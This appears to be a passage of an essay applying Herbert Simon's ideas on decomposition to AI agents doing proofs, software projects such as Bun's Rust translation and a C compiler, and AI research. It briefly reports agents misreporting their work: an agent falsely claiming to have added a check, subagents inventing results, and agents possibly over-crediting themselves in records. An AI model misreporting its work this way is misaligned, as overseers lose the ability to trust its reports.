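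Even stating a theorem formally is easy to get wrong. People wrote and reviewed the 50 formal statements from the *Annals of Mathematics*, and AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. For another seven, the audits found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem is false. FormalConjectures, a larger public collection, contains 3,604 statements, and its maintainers have accepted 511 corrections to them. A solver given a misstated theorem may prove it easily without proving the intended result.

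The Yang–Mills result led to a dispute of this sort. OpenAI gave the proof to five physicists, who announced on 10 November that they were satisfied. They had checked that the Lean statement matched the problem, although they did "not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the prize problem excludes unless the prover also establishes further properties. The two sides could agree that all of the roughly one million lines of Lean code are correct and still disagree about whether they prove what matters.

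Some of the preparation is quick. A person can check one formal statement against one page of a paper in about an hour, and the audits show that AI systems can already help. Judging the choice of question takes longer. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions OpenAI's model had answered were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anybody at the company had thought of them. They suspect that the model poses its own problems, and Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model chose the questions, and Lean could check many of the answers. Whether the questions were worth asking will become clear only as other mathematicians use the results or ignore them, which may take years.

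## Engineering work divided among AI agents

Simon's theory and the later work on interfaces imply that a software or other technical project should divide well among AI agents if the interfaces are settled beforehand, programs can test each piece, and the pieces affect one another only weakly. It should divide badly if the agents discover how the parts depend on one another only while building them. This prediction would be less credible if teams of agents did well on tightly coupled work with no agreed interfaces, or did badly when all three conditions held.

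### A million moves, one agent each

The cleanest test so far used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Language models that had to write out the whole solution could usually solve the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more. In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reported that GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, had solved the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move.

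The system, called MAKER, gave each move to a separate agent. The agent received the overall strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position, which the system passed to the next agent. For every move, MAKER collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It threw away answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because in trials overly long answers were more likely to be wrong.

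Voting works very well when each answer is usually right. Suppose an answer is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with each other. The first answer to lead by k votes is then right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). The table uses p = 0.999, roughly the accuracy of the shorter answers.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
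|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10^456 |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 35 per cent |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9 per cent |

Each extra vote costs about one more answer per move and cuts the errors a thousandfold.

Single-move pieces were probably smaller than necessary. Two answers that cover m moves agree on the right solution only if every move in both is right, so by the paper's formula the cost grows in proportion to 1/p^(m−1), where p is the chance that an agent gets a single move right. If agents stayed equally accurate in longer answers, which the paper gives reasons to doubt, pieces of 100 moves would cost about 10 per cent more than single moves, pieces of 1,000 moves 2.7 times as much, and pieces of 10,000 moves about 22,000 times as much. Pieces would then only have to be short compared with the roughly 1,000 moves an agent makes between errors.

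The result fits the prediction, but the experimenters supplied both the strategy and the division into moves, so the agents only had to carry out a plan. Each agent could also learn everything that mattered about the earlier moves from the position of the disks. The work could therefore be divided even though each move depended completely on the moves before it. A long chain of dependence is no obstacle to dividing work if each worker can hand over the state of the work briefly and without loss.

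MAKER also depended on its agents making different mistakes. When the experimenters ran the same 10,000 sampled moves twice, no move went wrong both times. In the full run, though, some moves were much harder than others for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Where agents tend to make the same mistake, voting would confirm it. The paper leaves open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide so finely.

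### Translating Bun

Some engineering resembles this puzzle more than it appears to. Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its developers had written it in the language Zig, and they kept having to fix crashes and leaks caused by mistakes in managing memory. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated all 535,496 lines in May 2026, a job Sumner thought would have taken a small team a year. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* gives the cost and the number of agents.

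A few months earlier, Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described a project that had less to start from. His agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor.

| | Bun's translation into Rust | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Fable 5, before its release | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Agents at once | about 64 | 16 |
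| Duration | 11 days | two weeks |
| Cost of running the model | about $165,000 | just under $20,000 |
| Code written | over a million lines | 100,000 lines |
| Existing checks | Bun's own test suite, with a million assertions | public compiler tests, and an established compiler, GCC |
| Human role | preparing rules, watching the output, correcting the process | writing tests and the software that ran the agents |

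Sumner settled the design rules first, spending about three hours with Claude on a guide to which Rust pattern should replace each Zig pattern. Agents then worked out how long each piece of memory in the program's data structures had to stay valid, while other agents checked their conclusions for errors. The results went into a file that every later agent could read. Sumner tried the procedure on three files before running it on all 1,448.

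For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others tried to find fault with it. The reviewers saw the new code but not the writer's reasoning, and they were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught, for example, code that the Rust compiler had accepted even though it released a block of memory while another library was still using it. In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) took Simon's work on organisations as a model and similarly restricted what each reviewing agent could see when agents wrote documents. Waites did not run a controlled comparison.

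About two minutes into the full run, the agents, which were all using one copy of the code, began to destroy one another's work. One agent set aside every unsaved change, another brought the changes back, and a command then discarded them. The files were nearly independent, but the agents shared one workspace, much as Merced's modules had separate functions but shared one piece of silicon. Sumner banned the commands responsible and divided the agents among four copies of the code.

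One of Sumner's decisions fits poorly with the watchmaker parable. He could have replaced Bun one part at a time and kept a working program throughout, as Hora would have done. Instead, the agents translated everything before any of it ran. Sumner chose this approach because a half-translated program needs temporary code to join its Zig parts to its Rust parts, and somebody later has to remove that code. Stable intermediate forms take extra work, which here would have included building interfaces that nobody wanted to keep. The translated files were still partial results that an agent could check against the originals, so an interruption would not have lost much work. But the tests could find faults only at the end, when the agents made the code compile, got each command to work, and then went through the test suite.

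Bun's translation confirms the prediction, but under very favourable conditions. Nearly every design question was already settled in the old program, and its tests were in a third language, so they worked on the new version without change. Sumner's account is also not independent, since he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. There is some outside evidence that the result works. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which Sumner had said had been running the Rust version since 17 June with hardly anyone noticing.

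### When the compiler stopped dividing

Carlini's agents had no manager and no common plan beyond his description of the compiler. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file with the task's name, did the work, merged its changes with the other agents' and removed the file. This was enough while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different test. Once 99 per cent of the tests passed, each agent took a different small open-source program and got the compiler to compile it.

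Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which Carlini calls "one giant task", and got stuck. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. The product was still divided into many files, but the test now covered the whole kernel, which either starts or doesn't, so a failure didn't show which file was to blame.

Carlini got the work moving again by changing the test. He had GCC, which was known to work, compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler compile only the rest. If that kernel worked, the fault was not in the new compiler's share of the files. If it failed, the agents could hand more files back to GCC and try again. Ten builds that each halve the number of possible files will find a single miscompiled file among 1,000. With this test, the agents could work on different files at the same time. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler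 had compiled both of two particular files, and the agents then had to search for pairs.

This is the clearest confirmation of the second half of the prediction, because the work stalled where nobody knew how to divide it, and adding agents didn't help. It also shows that the solution can take little work. However, Carlini found the solution himself, and it relied on a finished compiler that does the same job. A team building something without a predecessor can't swap in working parts to find which of its own are broken.

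Other work did not belong to any single part of the compiler. Agents often wrote code that duplicated what other agents had already written, so Carlini gave one of them the job of merging the duplicates. He assigned others to the compiler's speed, the efficiency of the code it produced, and the overall design. Towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones. He added automatic tests on every change, but he reports that this kept happening when he tried to remove the compiler's last limitations. One part of the Linux start-up code has to fit into 32 kilobytes, and the agents' compiler produced a version of more than 60, so it calls GCC for that part. Even at its best, the compiler produces slower programs than GCC does with all optimisations turned off. Size and speed depend on decisions throughout the compiler, so they are hard to assign to any one agent.

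Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, reviewed the code. According to Willison's (2026) summary, he was generally impressed and concluded that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates implementation. This fits Carlini's report that he spent most of his own time on the tests and the agents' environment.

The contribution of the division itself is harder to judge. When Carlini tested earlier models on the same project, Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, whereas the next model's compiler could. An even stronger model might do the whole job alone, or might need 16 agents only to finish sooner. One successful project isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

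### One agent against several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison of single agents and four kinds of team on the same, shorter tasks. In the first kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, a lead agent handed out the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated among themselves. The fourth combined a lead agent with direct exchanges among the agents. The comparison covered nine models and six sets of tasks, and teams and single agents had the same total budget of steps.

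| Tasks | Success of one agent | Change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 per cent | +57 to +81 per cent |
| Research on the web | 32 per cent | −35 to +9 per cent |
| Office work | 63 per cent | −11 to +6 per cent |
| Command-line work | 34 per cent | −19 to +2 per cent |
| Repairs to real software | 52 per cent | −15 to −2 per cent |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57 per cent | −70 to −39 per cent |

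The changes are relative, so the best team on the financial tasks succeeded 63 per cent of the time. Averaged over all the results, teams made almost no difference.

Kim and colleagues explain the extremes much as Simon would. To analyse a company, one agent can read the news, another can read the official filings and a third can study the effects on operations, and a lead agent can combine the findings. To make a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. Teams gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although looking up the recipe and the inventory takes no time, and they used their budget on messages about this three-step job.

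This is a weaker test of the theory than it looks, because Kim and colleagues judged how well the tasks divide after seeing the results. They could not have used their score for how complex and sequential each set of tasks is to predict which of the two to divide, since it is nearly the same for the financial tasks (0.41) and the Minecraft tasks (0.42). Their fuller formula explains about 37 per cent of the variation in success between combinations of model, team and task. A simpler formula, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36 per cent.

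The software repairs come closest to contradicting the prediction. They have automatic tests and scored as less sequential than the financial tasks, yet every kind of team did worse than a single agent. The losses are small, and each combination was tried on only 20 tasks, so some of them may be due to chance. Kim and colleagues offer another explanation, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. That fits Simon's account, since a solver that can handle the whole problem has no need to divide it. Weak coupling reduces the coordination needed to divide a task, but it doesn't ensure that dividing the task will improve the result.

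*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite case, in which the pieces overlap on purpose. Each of its 652 tasks pairs two features written for one of 12 open-source software libraries. The two features are compatible, but in about three-quarters of the tasks their reference solutions change the same code in conflicting ways. Two agents each built one feature in a separate copy of the program and could send each other messages. A script then merged their work and ran the tests for both features. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features.

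The messages reduced how often two agents edited the same lines, especially when an agent sent its plan at the start, but they made no significant difference to success. In one case, the agents agreed exactly who would edit which lines without agreeing on an interface, and never discussed what values their code should use. In another, an agent promised to add a check and falsely reported that it had, and its partner couldn't verify this because it couldn't see the other copy. The few teams that succeeded tended to make promises that left nothing to interpret.

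Khatua and colleagues also tried larger teams on 46 tasks where pairs did unusually well. Two agents succeeded 68.6 per cent of the time, three 46.5 per cent and four 30.0 per cent. If each agent had only its own independent chance of failing, teams of three and four would succeed about 57 and 47 per cent of the time. The actual rates are lower, as expected if trouble also arises between agents, because the number of pairs rises from one in a team of two to six in a team of four.

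These results support the prediction about coupled work, but the experiment didn't allow some ordinary remedies. Nobody wrote an interface first, the agents couldn't look at each other's code, and their work was merged only once, at the end, whereas a real team would usually merge several times along the way. The strongest models in both comparisons date from 2025. Later models may coordinate better, which would help teams, or may handle more alone, which would make teams less necessary. Neither study shows which effect is larger.

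*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes a middle course between one agent and many, in which a single agent replaces a team by calling on a library of "skills" that each do one team member's job. The single agent came close to the team's performance with far fewer tokens. It worked less well as the library grew, especially when several skills were similar. An agent that keeps track of the whole job doesn't have to inform other agents, but it does have to find the right skill. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy, which is Simon's remedy, helped with this too.

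### Letting the dependencies choose the split

In all these studies, a person or a model judged where to divide the work. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated where to divide it in *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks*. Their method applies to tasks made up of constraints. For example, Alice has to meet Bob and Charlie separately. Bob is free only in the afternoon and Charlie is free all day, so an agent that books Charlie for the afternoon leaves no time for Bob.

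The method draws a graph with a point for every unknown and a line between any two that appear in the same constraint. An algorithm then covers the graph with overlapping groups of unknowns, trying to keep the largest group as small as possible. Every constraint has to fall inside some group, and the groups have to form a tree in which all those containing a given unknown are connected. The smallest possible size of the largest group, minus one, is the graph's treewidth, which measures how much a solver has to consider at once.

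A problem can have low treewidth even when it can't be divided into separate modules. Suppose twelve choices with two options each form a chain, in which each choice interacts only with the next. Any division into separate groups cuts a link, which is how a few links tied whole designs together in Marengo and Dosi's random landscapes. But the chain has a treewidth of one. If the value of each link can be measured separately, a worker can take the first two choices and report the best value for each setting of the second, without choosing between those settings. The next worker adds the third choice and does the same. Covering all eleven linked pairs takes 44 evaluations, while testing every complete design would take 4,096. This works because each worker passes on a short table of possibilities, where an ordinary team would pass on a decision, so nobody has to guess what the next worker will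 need.

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on logic puzzles told as stories. When shown only the group of conditions it was working on, instead of all of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 58.1 per cent of the puzzles, up from 49.3. The weaker Llama 3 70B solved 36.5 per cent, up from 21.5. On a test of turning English questions into database queries, the method was right 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50.7 for a method in which the model explores several lines of reasoning.

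Zhou and colleagues' results are evidence, which the other comparisons lack, that measuring dependencies beforehand can help a designer decide how to divide the work. They acknowledge that the results come from old models and from tasks that an ordinary program can solve outright, and that many practical tasks can't be written down completely as constraints. The method starts from a full list of dependencies, which the agents that got stuck on the Linux kernel did not have.

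### Review becomes the bottleneck

Someone still has to decide whether the finished pieces belong together. In most software teams, a colleague reads each proposed change before it joins the main program. Suppose an engineer spends four days writing a change and one day reviewing a colleague's. If AI cuts the writing to less than half a day, she could write and review more than three times as many changes, but she would spend about 70 per cent of her time reviewing. If she still reviews for only one day in five, no more changes get reviewed than before.

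*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company after it introduced what the study calls a "2x mandate". The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Changes written by AI were about 56 per cent longer than others. They were accepted just as often but took about 22 per cent longer from start to finish, even after the researchers allowed for their size. Human reviewers did not get faster, and the company kept up by letting more changes skip human review.

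Other evidence is broadly consistent with this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people needed 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. At the company with the mandate, reviewers wrote more comments on AI-written changes but didn't ask for more rounds of revision. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public software from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very active people account for it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate was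 below 30 per cent.

This is consistent with Simon, who expected weak links between parts to matter in the long run. But it limits what a developer gains by dividing the writing, because a reviewer has to work out how a change affects everything else, and that work was not divided. Sumner did not read most of the million lines. He relied on the test suite and on agents as reviewers, and when something went wrong he corrected the process that produced the code. A team without such a test suite would be taking a much larger risk. The agents began on 4 May and took 11 days, but Willison found on 19 July that the latest regular release of Bun was still the Zig version of 12 May, with the Rust version available only as a preview. Sumner's team may have had reasons other than review to wait.

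Using AI reviewers is an obvious way to increase review capacity, and *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers about how they use them. It found that 79 per cent used AI to understand a change or guide their review, and 89 per cent checked whether the AI's comments were valid, which is a new task. Developers who used AI for reviewing still struggled with too many changes. The survey can't show cause and effect, but interviews suggested that people turn to AI reviewers because they already have more changes than they can read.

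## Research work divided among AI agents

In Simon's view, a scientist looking for a law searches a problem space with rules of thumb, much as a chess player looks for a move. If so, discovery needs no special kind of thinking, and a program with a few such rules should be able to find known laws in old data. Pat Langley, Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow tested this with a series of programs called BACON, described in their book *Scientific Discovery* (1987).

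### Kepler's third law in three steps

The first BACON program worked on columns of numbers. If all the values in a column were nearly the same, it reported a law. If two columns rose together, it divided one by the other, and if one rose while the other fell, it multiplied them. Each result became a new column, and the program applied the same rules to it.

Its best-known success was rediscovering Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to complete an orbit, P. The table uses modern values, with the Earth's distance and year as units.

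| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.45 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period, as Kepler announced in 1619.

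Later versions of BACON handled more quantities by dividing the work. To find the gas law, BACON started with data in which pressure varied while temperature and the amount of gas stayed constant, and found that pressure times volume was constant. It then treated that product as a single measurement and looked at how it varied with temperature, then with the amount of gas. This works because the effect of each quantity can be measured while the others are held constant. Coupled choices in a design are often harder to separate this way.

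### Who chose the columns

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992) that people had done much of the discovering before BACON started, by picking out the two quantities that matter and leaving out the planets' colours, brightness and everything else. Kepler had no table of those quantities. The astronomer Tycho Brahe, whose observations he used, had recorded the directions in which planets appeared, and working out their distances required a model of the solar system. In 1596 Kepler explained the spacing of the planets by fitting the five regular solids between their spheres, and he found the third law 22 years later.

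Some arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose a formula multiplies a power of D by a power of P, with whole-number exponents from −3 to 3. Leaving out reciprocals, there are only 24 such formulas, and a computer could test them all instantly without rules of thumb. With 20 columns instead of two, there would be 190 pairs and 4,560 formulas, which a computer could still test easily. Choosing two columns from a list is therefore easy for a machine, but Kepler had no such list to choose from.

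Simon's side could answer with his 1973 argument that a prepared problem is still a problem for whoever has to solve it. Yulin Qin and Simon (1990) gave 14 students the two columns of numbers without telling them what the numbers stood for, and only four found the law. Simon also worked on programs for other parts of science. KEKADA (1988), which he wrote with Deepak Kulkarni, modelled Hans Krebs's discovery of how the body makes urea. It proposed experiments, and when a result differed from what it had predicted, it switched to explaining the difference.

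These answers show that finding a law in prepared data is real work and that a program can choose its next experiment. But people also supplied KEKADA's chemical knowledge, so the answers don't show that a program could have prepared Kepler's table. Neither side disputed that the search for a formula can be separated from the choice of what to measure.

### What should split off and what should not

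Suppose the building firm wants to know why its houses cost more to heat than it predicted. An engineer can ask a colleague to write a program that reads the meters in 50 houses, and check it against a few readings taken by hand. She can also ask him to install the meters. She can describe each job briefly but completely, and test whether it is finished.

The choice of measure is harder to hand over. Fuel bills are easy to collect, but they depend on how warm each family likes its rooms. If the readings show that families open their windows because the air is stale, the firm should be asking about ventilation, and half the meters are in the wrong place. The question, the measure and the interpretation depend on one another, and any result may change all three. An engineer who delegates one of them has to explain most of what she knows about the others, and explain it again after the next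 result.

Simon's account therefore predicts that AI agents will take over code, experiments and formal proofs well before they take over choosing questions and measures and interpreting results. Agents that interpreted results well but couldn't get their experiments to run would count against it. So would agents that completed entire open-ended projects as reliably as they write code. The prediction does not specify how large the separable pieces are, because that depends on the solver.

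### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to TabPFN, a model for tables, differ from the data it is suited to. The original authors wrote the questions for the agents without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the results in the role of conference reviewers.

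For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional computing credit, its own virtual machine and access to the open web. It could delegate work to subagents. One subagent acted as a referee and saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, an agent found the cause and fixed it. The experimenters had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get caught in errors they couldn't resolve.

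The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who graded the first, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who graded the second, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Both thought the writing made it hard to tell what the agents had done.

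Both authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but problems arose when results were disappointing. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, based on small tests on artificial data, and then spent more than 100 hours on a paper about why detection fails. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that constantly made small corrections but never abandoned a project and started again.

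A weak result can mean that the idea is wrong, that the test was too small or that the question needs rephrasing. To decide which, a researcher has to consider the idea, the test and the question together. Simon gave roughly this work to his noticing mechanism.

Reviewing was partly separable, because an agent could delegate finding faults but still had to judge which of them should end the project. Across about fifteen rounds, the agents' own referee never accepted a draft, and it found many of the faults that the human experts found later. But it listed the fatal faults alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them much alike, adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the referee's record is limited evidence of its ability, since both papers were bad and a referee that rejected everything would have done equally well.

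Delegation inside the runs caused little harm. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught each error before it reached the paper. Rechecking the data can expose an invented result.

Some of the failure may come from the design of the experiment. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards negative results. They had six days, while the original authors spent months, though neither agent used even half of its $3,000. The software bug also forced one agent to restart 14 times and the other to restart five times, each time losing some of what it had in context, but their papers were about equally poor.

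When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent used its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, leaving little for testing the best one. It used a real dataset whose contents had shifted naturally, which the first agent had mostly failed to do, but it made nearly all of the first agent's other mistakes.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team already doubted that AI would soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's ability to do this kind of research. Even so, Simon's account predicts this pattern, and the success of the engineering surprised most of the forecasters.

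### Research interns

Kirgis and colleagues gave each whole project to one system. AI companies more often divide research, with people choosing the questions and agents doing much of the work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had by September reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still have to turn a problem into well-defined tasks, and OpenAI says they also set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

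By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. OpenAI sorted their output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents were doing more of every kind of work than in January, with large increases in technical help and in monitoring experiments. High-level planning was still "a minimal fraction" of the text they produced.

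That small fraction fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it. One sentence can set the goal for the next million tokens of code, so even if agents did all the planning, it would be a small share of the text. OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities is better evidence of who decides.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But researchers had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so agents completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length unaided.

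METR's tests give a very different impression. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, working without help, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Simon would expect this gap, because METR prepares its tasks beforehand and can score the results, whereas a researcher's request may be missing half its requirements. The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, since they involve different companies' models, OpenAI's figure covers six months in which its models improved, and a researcher may step in to save time even when the agent would have succeeded.

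The length of real research tasks that agents complete reliably without help might not have grown at all. OpenAI's report of rising success rates doesn't rule this out, because agents can succeed more often with human steering while the tasks they can finish alone stay the same length. If that length hasn't grown, models that improved quickly on prepared tasks over the same months gained much less on tasks that researchers actually set.

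The data are not enough to settle this because OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome its classifier couldn't determine. A program either runs or crashes, but an interpretation of a puzzling result often has no clear outcome for months. The omitted tasks therefore probably include much of the work that should be hardest for agents according to the theory, and a chart based on the rest could understate the difference between kinds of research. It could also understate progress on that work, since nobody measured it.

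### Claude leads 26 per cent

Anthropic tried to measure the division of labour more directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to follow how much of AI research AI performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains Epoch AI's scale for this measurement. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

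In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The share at AL4 could have risen from 1 to 26 per cent without any change in who chooses the questions. A researcher who writes "find out why this training run is unstable" has already chosen the question, and the share rises if agents become able to handle longer tasks of that kind. Agents taking over the choice would show up in the index only at AL5, where a system identifies the problem, works out what to do, and develops, tests and deploys the solution. Anthropic reports no change at AL5.

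Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. If the models consistently rated Claude too generously, both figures would be inflated, so the rise is harder to dismiss than the level. But the rise could still be misleading if the records had changed. Agents now write many of them, and an agent may give itself more credit for a task than a colleague would.

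METR has examined Anthropic's evidence on this subject twice. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought showed little because of its sample size, its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

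The evaluators had much more access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers go faster. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it, so access to a company's records evidently doesn't make them easy to interpret. *When AI Builds AI*, an earlier report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, warns that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

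### Whether the boundary has moved

The separable pieces of research work have clearly grown. In CORE-Bench, a benchmark that Anthropic discusses in *When AI builds itself*, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they could do nearly all the tasks. By the summer of 2026, agents could run the experiments for a new paper. Agents have also beaten people at some research tasks that a program can score, such as finding faster ways to train a small model.

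There is less evidence about choosing what to do. In principle, part of the choosing could also be split off, because picking the next step, with the record of the project in view, is a short task that somebody can judge soon afterwards. But this task is narrower than the one the agents in the two unpublished projects failed at. Each step in a project can be defensible, given the step before, and the sequence can still lead to a poor paper. Scoring single choices would not detect this unless the judge asked every time whether the project was still worth pursuing.

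How people spend their time has also changed in a way that fits the theory. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they had begun building tools to monitor the agents instead. Hiring managers increasingly looked for judgment and autonomy, and put less weight on technical expertise and implementation. The study comes from the company it describes, but a firm has little reason to change whom it hires just to support a claim about its product.

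The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic compares its situation to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that sets a limit on how much a whole process can speed up when only one part gets faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 70 spent on code and experiments and 30 on choosing what to do, interpreting results and changing course. If agents do the first part ten times faster, the project takes 37 days, and if they do it a hundred times faster, it still takes almost 31. Halving the other 30 days would save 15 days, while the second tenfold speed-up saves only about 6. So even a modest improvement in judgment would help a company in this position more than another large gain in coding speed.

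Training could produce such an improvement with a reliable judge of research quality. Kirgis and colleagues think AI referees might become one, since theirs consistently rejected bad drafts. Developers could then reward agents for good research as they now reward them for code that passes tests. But a referee that gives fatal and minor faults the same rank would teach agents to fix whatever is easiest, as the two agents did without being trained to.

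People can therefore hand over longer tasks than before, lasting days rather than hours. Nothing published so far shows that they can now also hand over decisions about a whole project, although the newest models have hardly been tested publicly on such decisions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. If those agents discard a failing approach on the second day and come back with a different question, the theory will need a shorter list of work that can't be handed over.

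## Whether decomposable problems are common or only easier to see

In 1962 Simon asked whether the world really consists of weakly linked parts or only looks that way because people overlook the rest, but he declined to settle "which is chicken and which is egg". The same doubt applies to problems. If people mostly solve problems that divide well into parts, the problems in textbooks and journals will mostly divide well, even if most problems do not.

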